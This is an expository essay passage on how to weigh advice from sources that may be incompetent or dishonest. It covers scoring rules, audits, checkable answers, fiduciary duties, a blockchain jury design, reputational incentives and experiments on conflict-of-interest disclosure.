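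Sincerity doesn't guarantee that errors fall evenly, though. A surveyor who honestly overlooked 40% of damp houses would cost both buyers exactly as much as the liar does. An incentive can produce such errors without conscious lying. In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) had advisors recommend one of two investments for a commission that depended on the choice. Advisors were more likely to give biased advice if they learned about the commission before evaluating the investments rather than after. Gneezy and colleagues attribute this to self-deception, which is easier before one has formed a view. A client should therefore look at which way an advisor's errors lean, whether or not the advisor is sincere.

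The direction of errors matters even more when the client averages several estimates. If ten honest valuers each miss the price of a house by about $10,000, independently and as often too high as too low, their average will typically be off by about $3,200. If ten others know the price and all add $10,000 to please the seller, their average will still be off by $10,000. But a client who knows that they do this can subtract $10,000 and get the exact price. Knowing how accurate the honest valuers are wouldn't allow the client to do the same with their estimates.

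### When the record stops applying

An honest advisor's accuracy depends on how hard the question is, while a dishonest advisor's also depends on what they stand to gain, which can change suddenly. Watson and Morgan (2024), in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information*, had pairs of people answer the same questions in turn and let the first player advise the second. The players' payoffs made them partners, rivals or neither. Advice was least honest between rivals, who presumably knew as much as the partners did. When second players had a choice, they preferred to see the first player's actual answer rather than their advice.

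The client can estimate how large an allowance this justifies. Take the surveyor who knows the answer 95% of the time and reports it faithfully five times in six, and suppose there is a 10% chance that this surveyor now has a strong reason to mislead and will certainly lie. If so, *r* is 0.05; otherwise it is still 0.80. The client should therefore expect an *r* of 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725, which lowers the surveyor's weight by 30% in a vote weighted by log odds. If the client is sure that nothing has changed, the allowance is zero.

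A sincere advisor's past accuracy can also fail to predict future accuracy. If the next house is unusually hard to inspect, the sincere surveyor's competence might fall from 0.80 to 0.60 and the more expert liar's from 0.95 to 0.90. With honesty unchanged, the liar would be right 77% of the time and the sincere surveyor 60%. It therefore makes sense to trust an honest advisor more than an equally accurate dishonest one when incentives are likely to change more than difficulty, and less when difficulty is likely to change more.

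Liars can also adjust to the client. In *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, Chung and Harbaugh (2017) tested a game in which an expert recommends one of two actions and the decision maker may take either or neither. Decision makers partly discounted recommendations that suited a biased expert. When decision makers were unsure whether the expert was biased, biased experts lied more. A liar's *r* thus depends partly on what the client believes, whereas a sincere advisor's mistakes don't become more frequent because someone relies on the advice.

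An honest advisor can also tell the client how sure they are. Suppose the sincere surveyor is certain and right about half the houses, but right about only 60% of the rest. If the surveyor says which houses are in which group, the average report provides 0.51 bits of information, compared with 0.28 bits if the client knows only that reports are right 80% of the time. The liar may know just as well which reports are doubtful, but the client can't trust the liar to identify them.

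### When the liar is the better choice

These arguments concern advisors who are equally accurate. They don't support a general preference for honesty, because a sincere advisor at chance provides no useful information. When *c* is 1/2, *r* is 1/2 however honest the advisor is, and skilled questioning can't help because the advisor doesn't have the knowledge.

A knowledgeable liar can be useful if the client can easily test the answers. Suppose a thief knows the six-digit code to a safe and gives it correctly one time in five, at random. Someone who tries each code the thief offers will need five attempts on average. An honest bystander who doesn't know the code and tries the possibilities in turn will need about 500,000. This approach fails if wrong attempts have serious consequences, such as the safe locking permanently after three errors.

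A report against a liar's interest is credible even without a test, as when the stock advisor who may be biased says "don't buy." If the sellers' surveyor reports damp, the buyer can be certain of it, whereas the same report from the sincere surveyor is right only 80% of the time. But the buyer has to know whom the liar works for, because a surveyor secretly paid by a rival buyer would have the opposite bias.

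The second experiment by Oktar and colleagues suggests that a liar's advice can also be useful when the liar and the listener share interests. But they may share interests on one question and not on another. In a later version of their paper, Chung and Harbaugh give the example of a salesperson who recommends one of two products to a customer who may buy neither. If both products pay the same commission, the salesperson has no reason to lie about which is better for the customer, but still gains from a sale. The customer can use the advice to choose between the products, but should be warier of it when deciding whether to buy either.

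## Which safeguards answer which failing?

A customer who knows that a salesperson earns a commission can give the sales pitch less weight. The shop, which has more options, can address the salesperson's honesty by ending the commission, or their competence by teaching them about the products. It can also let customers test the products before paying.

The table sorts the main safeguards by the property they act on.

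| Safeguard | Acts on | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on known answers | Competence | Shows whether the advisor does better than chance | The advisor may answer honestly in the test and lie later |
| Credentials | Competence | Let the client rely on someone else's test | The issuer may be careless |
| Training | Competence | Raises *c* | Makes a liar more harmful |
| Members with different sources | Competence of the panel | Makes shared mistakes rarer | Makes no single member more accurate |
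| Removing conflicts of interest | Honesty | Takes away a reason to misreport | May exclude the people who know most |
| Proper scoring rule | Honesty | Pays most for stating one's real belief | Someone else may pay more for a lie |
| Random audits | Honesty | Make lying risky | Miss lies that are rare or well timed |
| Checkable answers | Honesty | Let the client reject false answers | Useless if the advisor has no answer |

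### Safeguards for competence

A client can test an advisor with questions whose answers the client already knows. On a test of 150 yes-or-no questions with a pass mark of 86, someone who guesses passes about 4% of the time, and someone who is right 60% of the time passes about 77% of the time. This roughly meets the usual statistical standard, which lets guessers pass at most 5% of the time (the significance level) and better advisors at least 80% of the time (the power). To meet that standard, the test needs about 23 questions to distinguish an advisor who is right 75% of the time from a guesser, but more than 15,000 for an advisor who is right 51% of the time.

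If 100 guessers take the 150-question test, about four will pass. A client who chooses the best of many candidates should therefore test that person again with new questions.

A test measures how often an advisor's answers are right, so it reveals competence only if the advisor tries to do well. A high score is good evidence of knowledge even if the advisor is dishonest, because guessing almost never produces one. A low score is weaker evidence of ignorance, since the advisor may be hiding what they know. Neither score shows whether the advisor will be honest when lying would benefit them.

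Credentials save the client from having to write a test, but the client then depends on the issuer's standards. A credential also covers only particular subjects, so a dental licence is no evidence that its holder can judge a contract.

Training makes advisors more competent, but it improves their reports only if they say what they believe more often than not. A panel can also benefit from members who use different sources, because they are less likely to make the same error, even if none of them is more accurate alone.

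### Removing the reason to lie

The most direct safeguard for honesty is to remove the advisor's conflict of interest. By 2000 many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, according to Cain's dissertation *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. A firm that reported a client's false accounts risked losing its consulting work for that client. *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, mentions rules that led firms to separate the two businesses.

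Removing a conflict of interest may also improve competence. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that most doctors with ties to drug companies don't knowingly choose a worse drug for the money. When the best treatment is uncertain, they may sincerely conclude that the one that pays them is best. The conflict then lowers *c* but not *h*.

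Removing the conflict can raise or lower *r*, depending on the method. Suppose an expert with a *c* of 0.95 has a business tie that reduces *h* to 0.90, so that *r* is 0.86. If the expert gives up the tie and becomes fully honest, *r* rises to 0.95. But if the client replaces the expert with an honest outsider whose *c* is 0.80, *r* falls to 0.80.

### Paying for honest forecasts

A scoring rule pays an advisor according to what they forecast and what then happens. It is proper if the advisor can expect to earn the most by reporting exactly what they believe. Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, give the standard example, the quadratic score

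1 − (*q* − *Y*)²

For a yes-or-no event, *q* is the probability the advisor states, and *Y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster believes that rain is 70% likely. If she says 70%, she scores 0.91 if it rains and 0.51 if it stays dry, so she expects 0.79. If she says 100%, she scores 1 or 0 and expects only 0.70. If she says 50%, she gets 0.75 either way. In general, a forecaster who believes the probability is *p* but says *q* expects to score (*q* − *p*)² less than if she had said *p*.

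Some reasonable-looking scoring rules are not proper. If the score were 1 minus the absolute difference between *q* and *Y*, the same forecaster would expect a score of 0.58 for saying 70% and 0.70 for saying 100%, so she would do better by exaggerating.

The quadratic score also rewards knowledge. An honest forecaster who is always certain and right scores 1, while one who knows nothing and says 50% scores 0.75. The difference gives the second forecaster a reason to learn more, but the rule can't supply the knowledge.

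Small lies cost the forecaster little. If a perfect score is worth $100, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% loses $1 on average by saying 80%, and $9 by saying 100%. An umbrella seller could pay her $10 to say 100%. Getting a forecaster who believes 5% to say 95% would cost at least $81.

Frongillo and colleagues use the same idea to deal with evidence that experts share. Suppose three experts are estimating a company's profit. Each has seen the same public report, which adds $10 million to the estimate, and one private piece of evidence. The private evidence adds $3 million, −$2 million and $5 million, so the experts forecast $13 million, $8 million and $15 million. Nobody can tell from these forecasts alone how much evidence the experts share.

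The client then asks the first expert to predict the second expert's forecast. The public report is the only part of the second expert's evidence she knows, and she has no reason to expect the private part to point up or down, so she predicts $10 million. The client can now subtract that shared $10 million from each forecast, add up the private parts that remain, and add the $10 million back once, which gives $16 million.

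The client scores the second expert against the company's actual profit and the first expert against the second's forecast. Frongillo and colleagues show that telling the truth is then the only equilibrium. They assume that each expert understands how the other's evidence arises and cares only about their own score. Experts who could agree on their answers beforehand, or who had taken bribes from a rival company, might behave differently.

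### Random audits

An auditor can check some of an advisor's reports after the fact. If 1% of the reports are lies, 100 random audits have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of including at least one lie. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 audits.

These figures assume that lies are as common among the audited reports as among the rest. If the auditor checks only the largest contracts, an advisor can lie about small ones without being caught, no matter how many audits there are.

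An audit can also deter lying. If a lie earns an advisor $1,000 and the auditor checks one report in 100, the penalty has to exceed $100,000 to make the lie unprofitable. But an audit that only compares reports with the facts doesn't distinguish lies from mistakes. If the penalty applies to every false report, an honest advisor who is wrong 5% of the time will lose $50 per report on average. That advisor may start refusing difficult questions, which are often the ones clients most need help with. A fairer penalty requires evidence of what the advisor believed.

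### Answers the client can check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. If an advisor says that 8,051 is not prime because it is 83 × 97, the client can verify this by multiplying, without relying on the advisor's honesty.

In the 1980s computer scientists developed a more general version called an interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited abilities questions a prover who may be far more capable. It has to meet two conditions:

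- Completeness: if the claim is true, a capable and honest prover can almost always convince the verifier.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier, however clever or dishonest.

Suppose an advisor tells a colour-blind client that two gloves, which look identical to the client, are different colours. The client holds one in each hand, puts both hands behind his back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the gloves. He then shows them again and asks the advisor whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, an advisor with normal vision will always know. If they are the same, even the cleverest liar can only guess, and has less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row.

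Now suppose the advisor is colour-blind too. She will fail the test whether or not the gloves match. The test therefore protects the client from believing an unsupported claim, but he still doesn't know the gloves' colours.

When a client accepts only answers that pass a sound check, nearly all the accepted answers are true, even if *h* is 0. The number of answers the client gets depends on what the advisor knows. An advisor who knows the answers to 30 questions out of 100 can prove at most 30. A dishonest advisor may prove fewer, because the check can't stop them from withholding answers they know. Many questions have no such check. For example, a doctor can't prove to a patient today that an operation will succeed next month.

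### The duties of care and loyalty

US law makes a similar division for investment advisers. They are fiduciaries, meaning they must act for the client's benefit, and they owe the client a duty of care and a duty of loyalty (US Securities and Exchange Commission, Federal Register, 2019).

The duty of care includes giving advice in the client's best interest, seeking the best execution of trades, and monitoring the client's investments throughout the relationship. An adviser who recommends a fund without checking its fees would breach this duty even if the recommendation was sincere. The duty of loyalty concerns conflicts of interest. An adviser who knows that a fund is too expensive but recommends it for the commission would breach both duties, because the advice is bad for the client and puts the adviser's interest first.

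The legal duties of care and loyalty don't match competence and honesty exactly. The duty of care concerns what the adviser does, so a careful adviser can still be wrong. The duty of loyalty covers more than lying. Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Adopts Interpretive Guidance on Investment Adviser Fiduciary Duty* (2019) quotes the aim of exposing or eliminating any conflict that might sway an adviser "consciously or unconsciously". An adviser who sincerely believes in a fund because selling it pays well is honest by the definition of *h*, but the duty of loyalty still covers the conflict.

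### A jury system that treats both

*Accord*, the October 2026 design for juries on a blockchain, calls honesty and competence "different properties" and has separate safeguards for each.

Suppose a client refuses to pay a freelancer $2,000 because they disagree about whether the work was finished. The system randomly draws three jurors from a pool of people who have each deposited at least $1,000. Someone with a larger deposit is more likely to be drawn but still gets only one vote. In the paper's example, a juror who votes against the final ruling loses $200. If one juror dissents and there is no appeal, each of the other two gets a $7 fee and half of the dissenter's $200.

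The deposits protect honesty because a briber has to compensate jurors for what they risk. At a minimum of $205 each, bribing two of the three jurors would cost $410, much less than the $2,000 in dispute. But the losing side can appeal to a panel of seven, then 15, then 31. If it appeals every time, the briber has to buy a majority of each of the four panels, 30 jurors in total, for at least $6,150. The protection therefore depends on the cheated party being willing to appeal. The first appeal costs $75, including a $35 bond that the party later gets back. *Accord* acknowledges that a briber could also pay the cheated party not to appeal.

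An attacker can instead join the pool under many names. With 40% of the deposits, the attacker would control a majority of a three-member panel about 35% of the time and a 31-member panel about 13% of the time. With 60%, the figures would be 65% and 87%, so an appeal to a larger panel would help the attacker.

Each juror first publishes a scrambled version of their vote that nobody else can read, then reveals the vote after everyone has done so or the deadline has passed. This stops jurors from copying each other, so it protects independence as well as honesty. It doesn't stop bribery, because a juror can prove their vote to a briber by privately sharing the information needed to unscramble it.

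The creator of a pool can address competence by requiring a credential. A pool that settles disputes about dental work might admit only licensed dentists, and the system checks that each licence is still valid before giving its holder a seat. This requirement selects among candidates who already differ in knowledge, but according to the paper, "no mechanism whatsoever creates competence."

Choosing better jurors can improve a panel much more than adding jurors. If honest jurors err independently and each is right 55% of the time, a panel of three is right 57% of the time and a panel of 31 is right 71% of the time. If each juror is right 90% of the time, a panel of three is right 97% of the time. Credentials don't make jurors independent, though, since dentists who trained at the same school may share a mistaken belief.

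### Rewarding agreement

*Accord* pays jurors for agreeing with the final ruling, because it has no way to find out the right answer except by asking them. If every juror expects the others to recognise the truth, voting for the truth is the best way to agree with them. But a juror who expects the others to be wrong has a reason to misreport.

Suppose a juror with unusual technical knowledge is fairly sure that the freelancer finished the work, but thinks there is a 70% chance that the final ruling will favour the client. Assume that agreeing with the ruling earns $107 and disagreeing costs $200, as in the example with one dissenter. If she votes for the freelancer, she loses about $108 on average. If she votes for the client, she gains about $15 on average, so the deposit that was meant to keep her honest gives her a reason not to share what only she knows.

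The possibility of an appeal reduces this problem. Payments for every panel depend on the final ruling, so a juror in the minority on the first panel gets the whole fee pot and a share of the others' lost deposits if a later panel agrees with her. The prospect of a better-informed panel therefore makes honesty safer. If she expects all the panels to make the same mistake, she still does best by voting with them.

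### Experts who want to look able

Rewarding advisors for a good reputation avoids the need for a jury, but it can lead them to hide evidence. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who wants to be thought well informed. The expert receives a private signal and makes a report, which an evaluator later compares with what happened.

In the simplest version, there are two possible outcomes and the expert doesn't know their own ability. If *E* is their expected ability on a scale from 0 to 1, the expert's signal is right with probability (1 + *E*)/2. The expert reports the signal truthfully only if the initial probability of each outcome is between (1 − *E*)/2 and (1 + *E*)/2. For a signal that is right 70% of the time, *E* is 0.4, so the initial probability must be between 30% and 70%.

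Suppose a bank asks such an expert about a borrower whom everyone considers 80% likely to repay. If the expert's signal is bad, the probability of repayment falls to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. Repayment is still more likely than default, so an expert who wants to be proved right reports a good signal. A bank that requires a 75% chance of repayment would have refused the loan if it had known about the bad signal.

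If the expert would say the same thing after either signal, the bank learns nothing, even though the expert's prediction is right 80% of the time. The expert is misreporting the evidence, not which outcome is more likely, since they do expect repayment. A proper scoring rule would pay most for an answer of 63%, but the expert might still give a different answer if they cared more about their reputation than the payment.

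Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when signals can take a continuous range of values, experts with these motives almost never reveal everything they know. In their main examples, experts shade their reports towards what people already expect, because an extreme prediction looks as if it came from a poor signal. Competition between experts doesn't remove the problem in their model. Experts who know their own ability instead exaggerate to look well informed if the evaluator expects them to state their overall conclusion, not just their signal.

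The theory has some experimental support. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that people were more likely to report truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the model predicts.

Stock analysts' forecasts fit it only in part. Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao (2026), in *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking*, compared forecasts of companies' earnings and of their capital expenditure (spending on things like buildings and equipment). In each pair of forecasts, made between 2007 and 2025, the same analyst predicted both for the same company on the same day. Analysts changed their earnings forecasts too little in response to news and their capital expenditure forecasts too much.

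Banerjee and colleagues explain the first result by supposing that analysts lose something for being wrong and something for standing out:

−(*k* − *θ*)² − *ρ*(*k* − *K*)²

Here *k* is the analyst's forecast, *θ* is the true figure, *K* is the average forecast, and *ρ* is the penalty for standing out relative to the penalty for being wrong. An analyst who expects earnings of $2.30 a share, and expects others to say $2.00, does best to forecast $2.20 if *ρ* is 0.5. An investor who averages many such forecasts will give too little weight to what each analyst knows privately.

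One proposed explanation for the second result is that analysts like to believe their information is good. Investors monitor earnings forecasts closely, so overconfidence about them hurts analysts, but capital expenditure is harder to verify and matters less to an analyst's career. If this is right, close monitoring makes analysts' beliefs more realistic but still leaves them a reason to shade their reports towards the average. The data show only the pattern of errors, so other explanations remain possible.

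### Experts who want to look unbiased

An advisor may also misreport to avoid looking biased, as when an otherwise honest financial advisor recommends against buying a stock they believe in. In Morris's example, a social scientist who isn't racist thinks affirmative action is a poor way to fight racism, but recommends it anyway so that policy makers will keep listening to her.

Morris distinguishes three effects of judging advisors on their past advice. Biased advisors distort their advice less, because they want to be trusted later. The decision maker also learns who is biased. But unbiased advisors may stop giving sincere advice. Any of the three effects can be the largest. Sometimes the decision maker would do better to promise not to hold today's advice against the advisor, if they could make that promise credible.

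### When disclosure makes advice worse

Many regulators let advisors keep a conflict of interest as long as they disclose it. Disclosure should help clients decide how much to discount the advice, but it may also change the advice.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with 147 students. Some acted as clients and estimated the value of coins in six jars, which they saw for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Others acted as advisors. They examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to a client.

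The researchers paid all clients for accuracy. They paid one group of advisors for their clients' accuracy and the others for how much their clients overestimated. Half of the reports from advisors paid for overestimation carried a notice of this incentive in large type. The researchers also paid all advisors for the accuracy of a private estimate. The difference between this estimate and the public suggestion shows roughly how far the advisors departed from what they believed.

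In the dissertation, Cain describes a second experiment, which had 261 participants and used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisors had more information than clients about taxes and the prices of similar houses, and each client kept the same advisor for all four rounds.

| | Jars: advice minus advisor's own estimate | Jars: client's average error | Houses: advice minus advisor's own estimate | Houses: client's average pay per round |
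|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | $0.82 | $5.25 | $1,142 to $3,840 | $1.86 |
| Conflict, not disclosed | $3.32 | $5.14 | $31,351 | $1.37 |
| Conflict, disclosed | $7.10 | $6.69 | $51,562 | $0.87 |

The range in the first row covers two groups of advisors without a conflict, including one whose advisors disclosed how the researchers paid them. The advisors' private estimates of the house prices averaged between about $200,500 and $204,000 in all four groups. The conflict therefore changed their advice much more than their private estimates.

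Disclosure led clients to reduce conflicted advisors' house price suggestions by about $14,000 more, but this wasn't enough because the suggestions were about $19,000 higher. The coin experiment is harder to interpret because participants generally underestimated the value of the jars. Inflated advice was therefore sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice, and discounting it could make a client less accurate. This may be why an undisclosed conflict didn't increase the average error. The house experiment mostly avoided this problem because advisors without a conflict overestimated three of the four prices.

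Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggest two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisors may exaggerate more because they expect clients to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Their 2011 paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, reports later experiments on both mechanisms.

Clients may also be unable to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read that the figure was random, and others that it came from someone trying to make them answer too high or too low. The figures strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

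Sah repeated the house-price experiment in 2019 and again found that disclosure made the advice more biased. Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure changed clients' estimates, their accuracy or how much clients discounted the advice. But when Sah combined the results with those of the original experiment, clients earned less with disclosure.

Other experiments have found that disclosure makes advice less biased when clients can punish bad advisors, when advisors can build a reputation, or when professional norms require them to put clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lies unusually easy to identify. In some, advisors knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so any suggestion outside it was plainly a lie. In one, if a client chose to impose sanctions, the system automatically punished every advisor who had given bad advice. A patient can rarely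 tell whether a doctor's recommendation was a lie, a sincere mistake or good advice that turned out badly.

The objection also limits what we can conclude from the original experiments. Their advisors mostly exaggerated knowingly, whereas Cain and Banker think that conflicts in medicine usually bias doctors without their noticing. A doctor who sincerely believes in a drug isn't lying and has no guilt for disclosure to ease, so disclosure may not make the advice worse. But it won't correct the doctor's belief either, and the patient still has to work out how far to discount the advice.

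Whether disclosure helps also depends on the market. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports another coin-jar experiment, in which advisors had reputations to protect, and concludes that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisors compete for clients. Cain expects disclosure to work best for people who regularly deal with conflicted advisors and have learned how much to discount their advice, such as institutional investors. Someone buying a house has much less practice and may never find out what the houses they turned down sold for.
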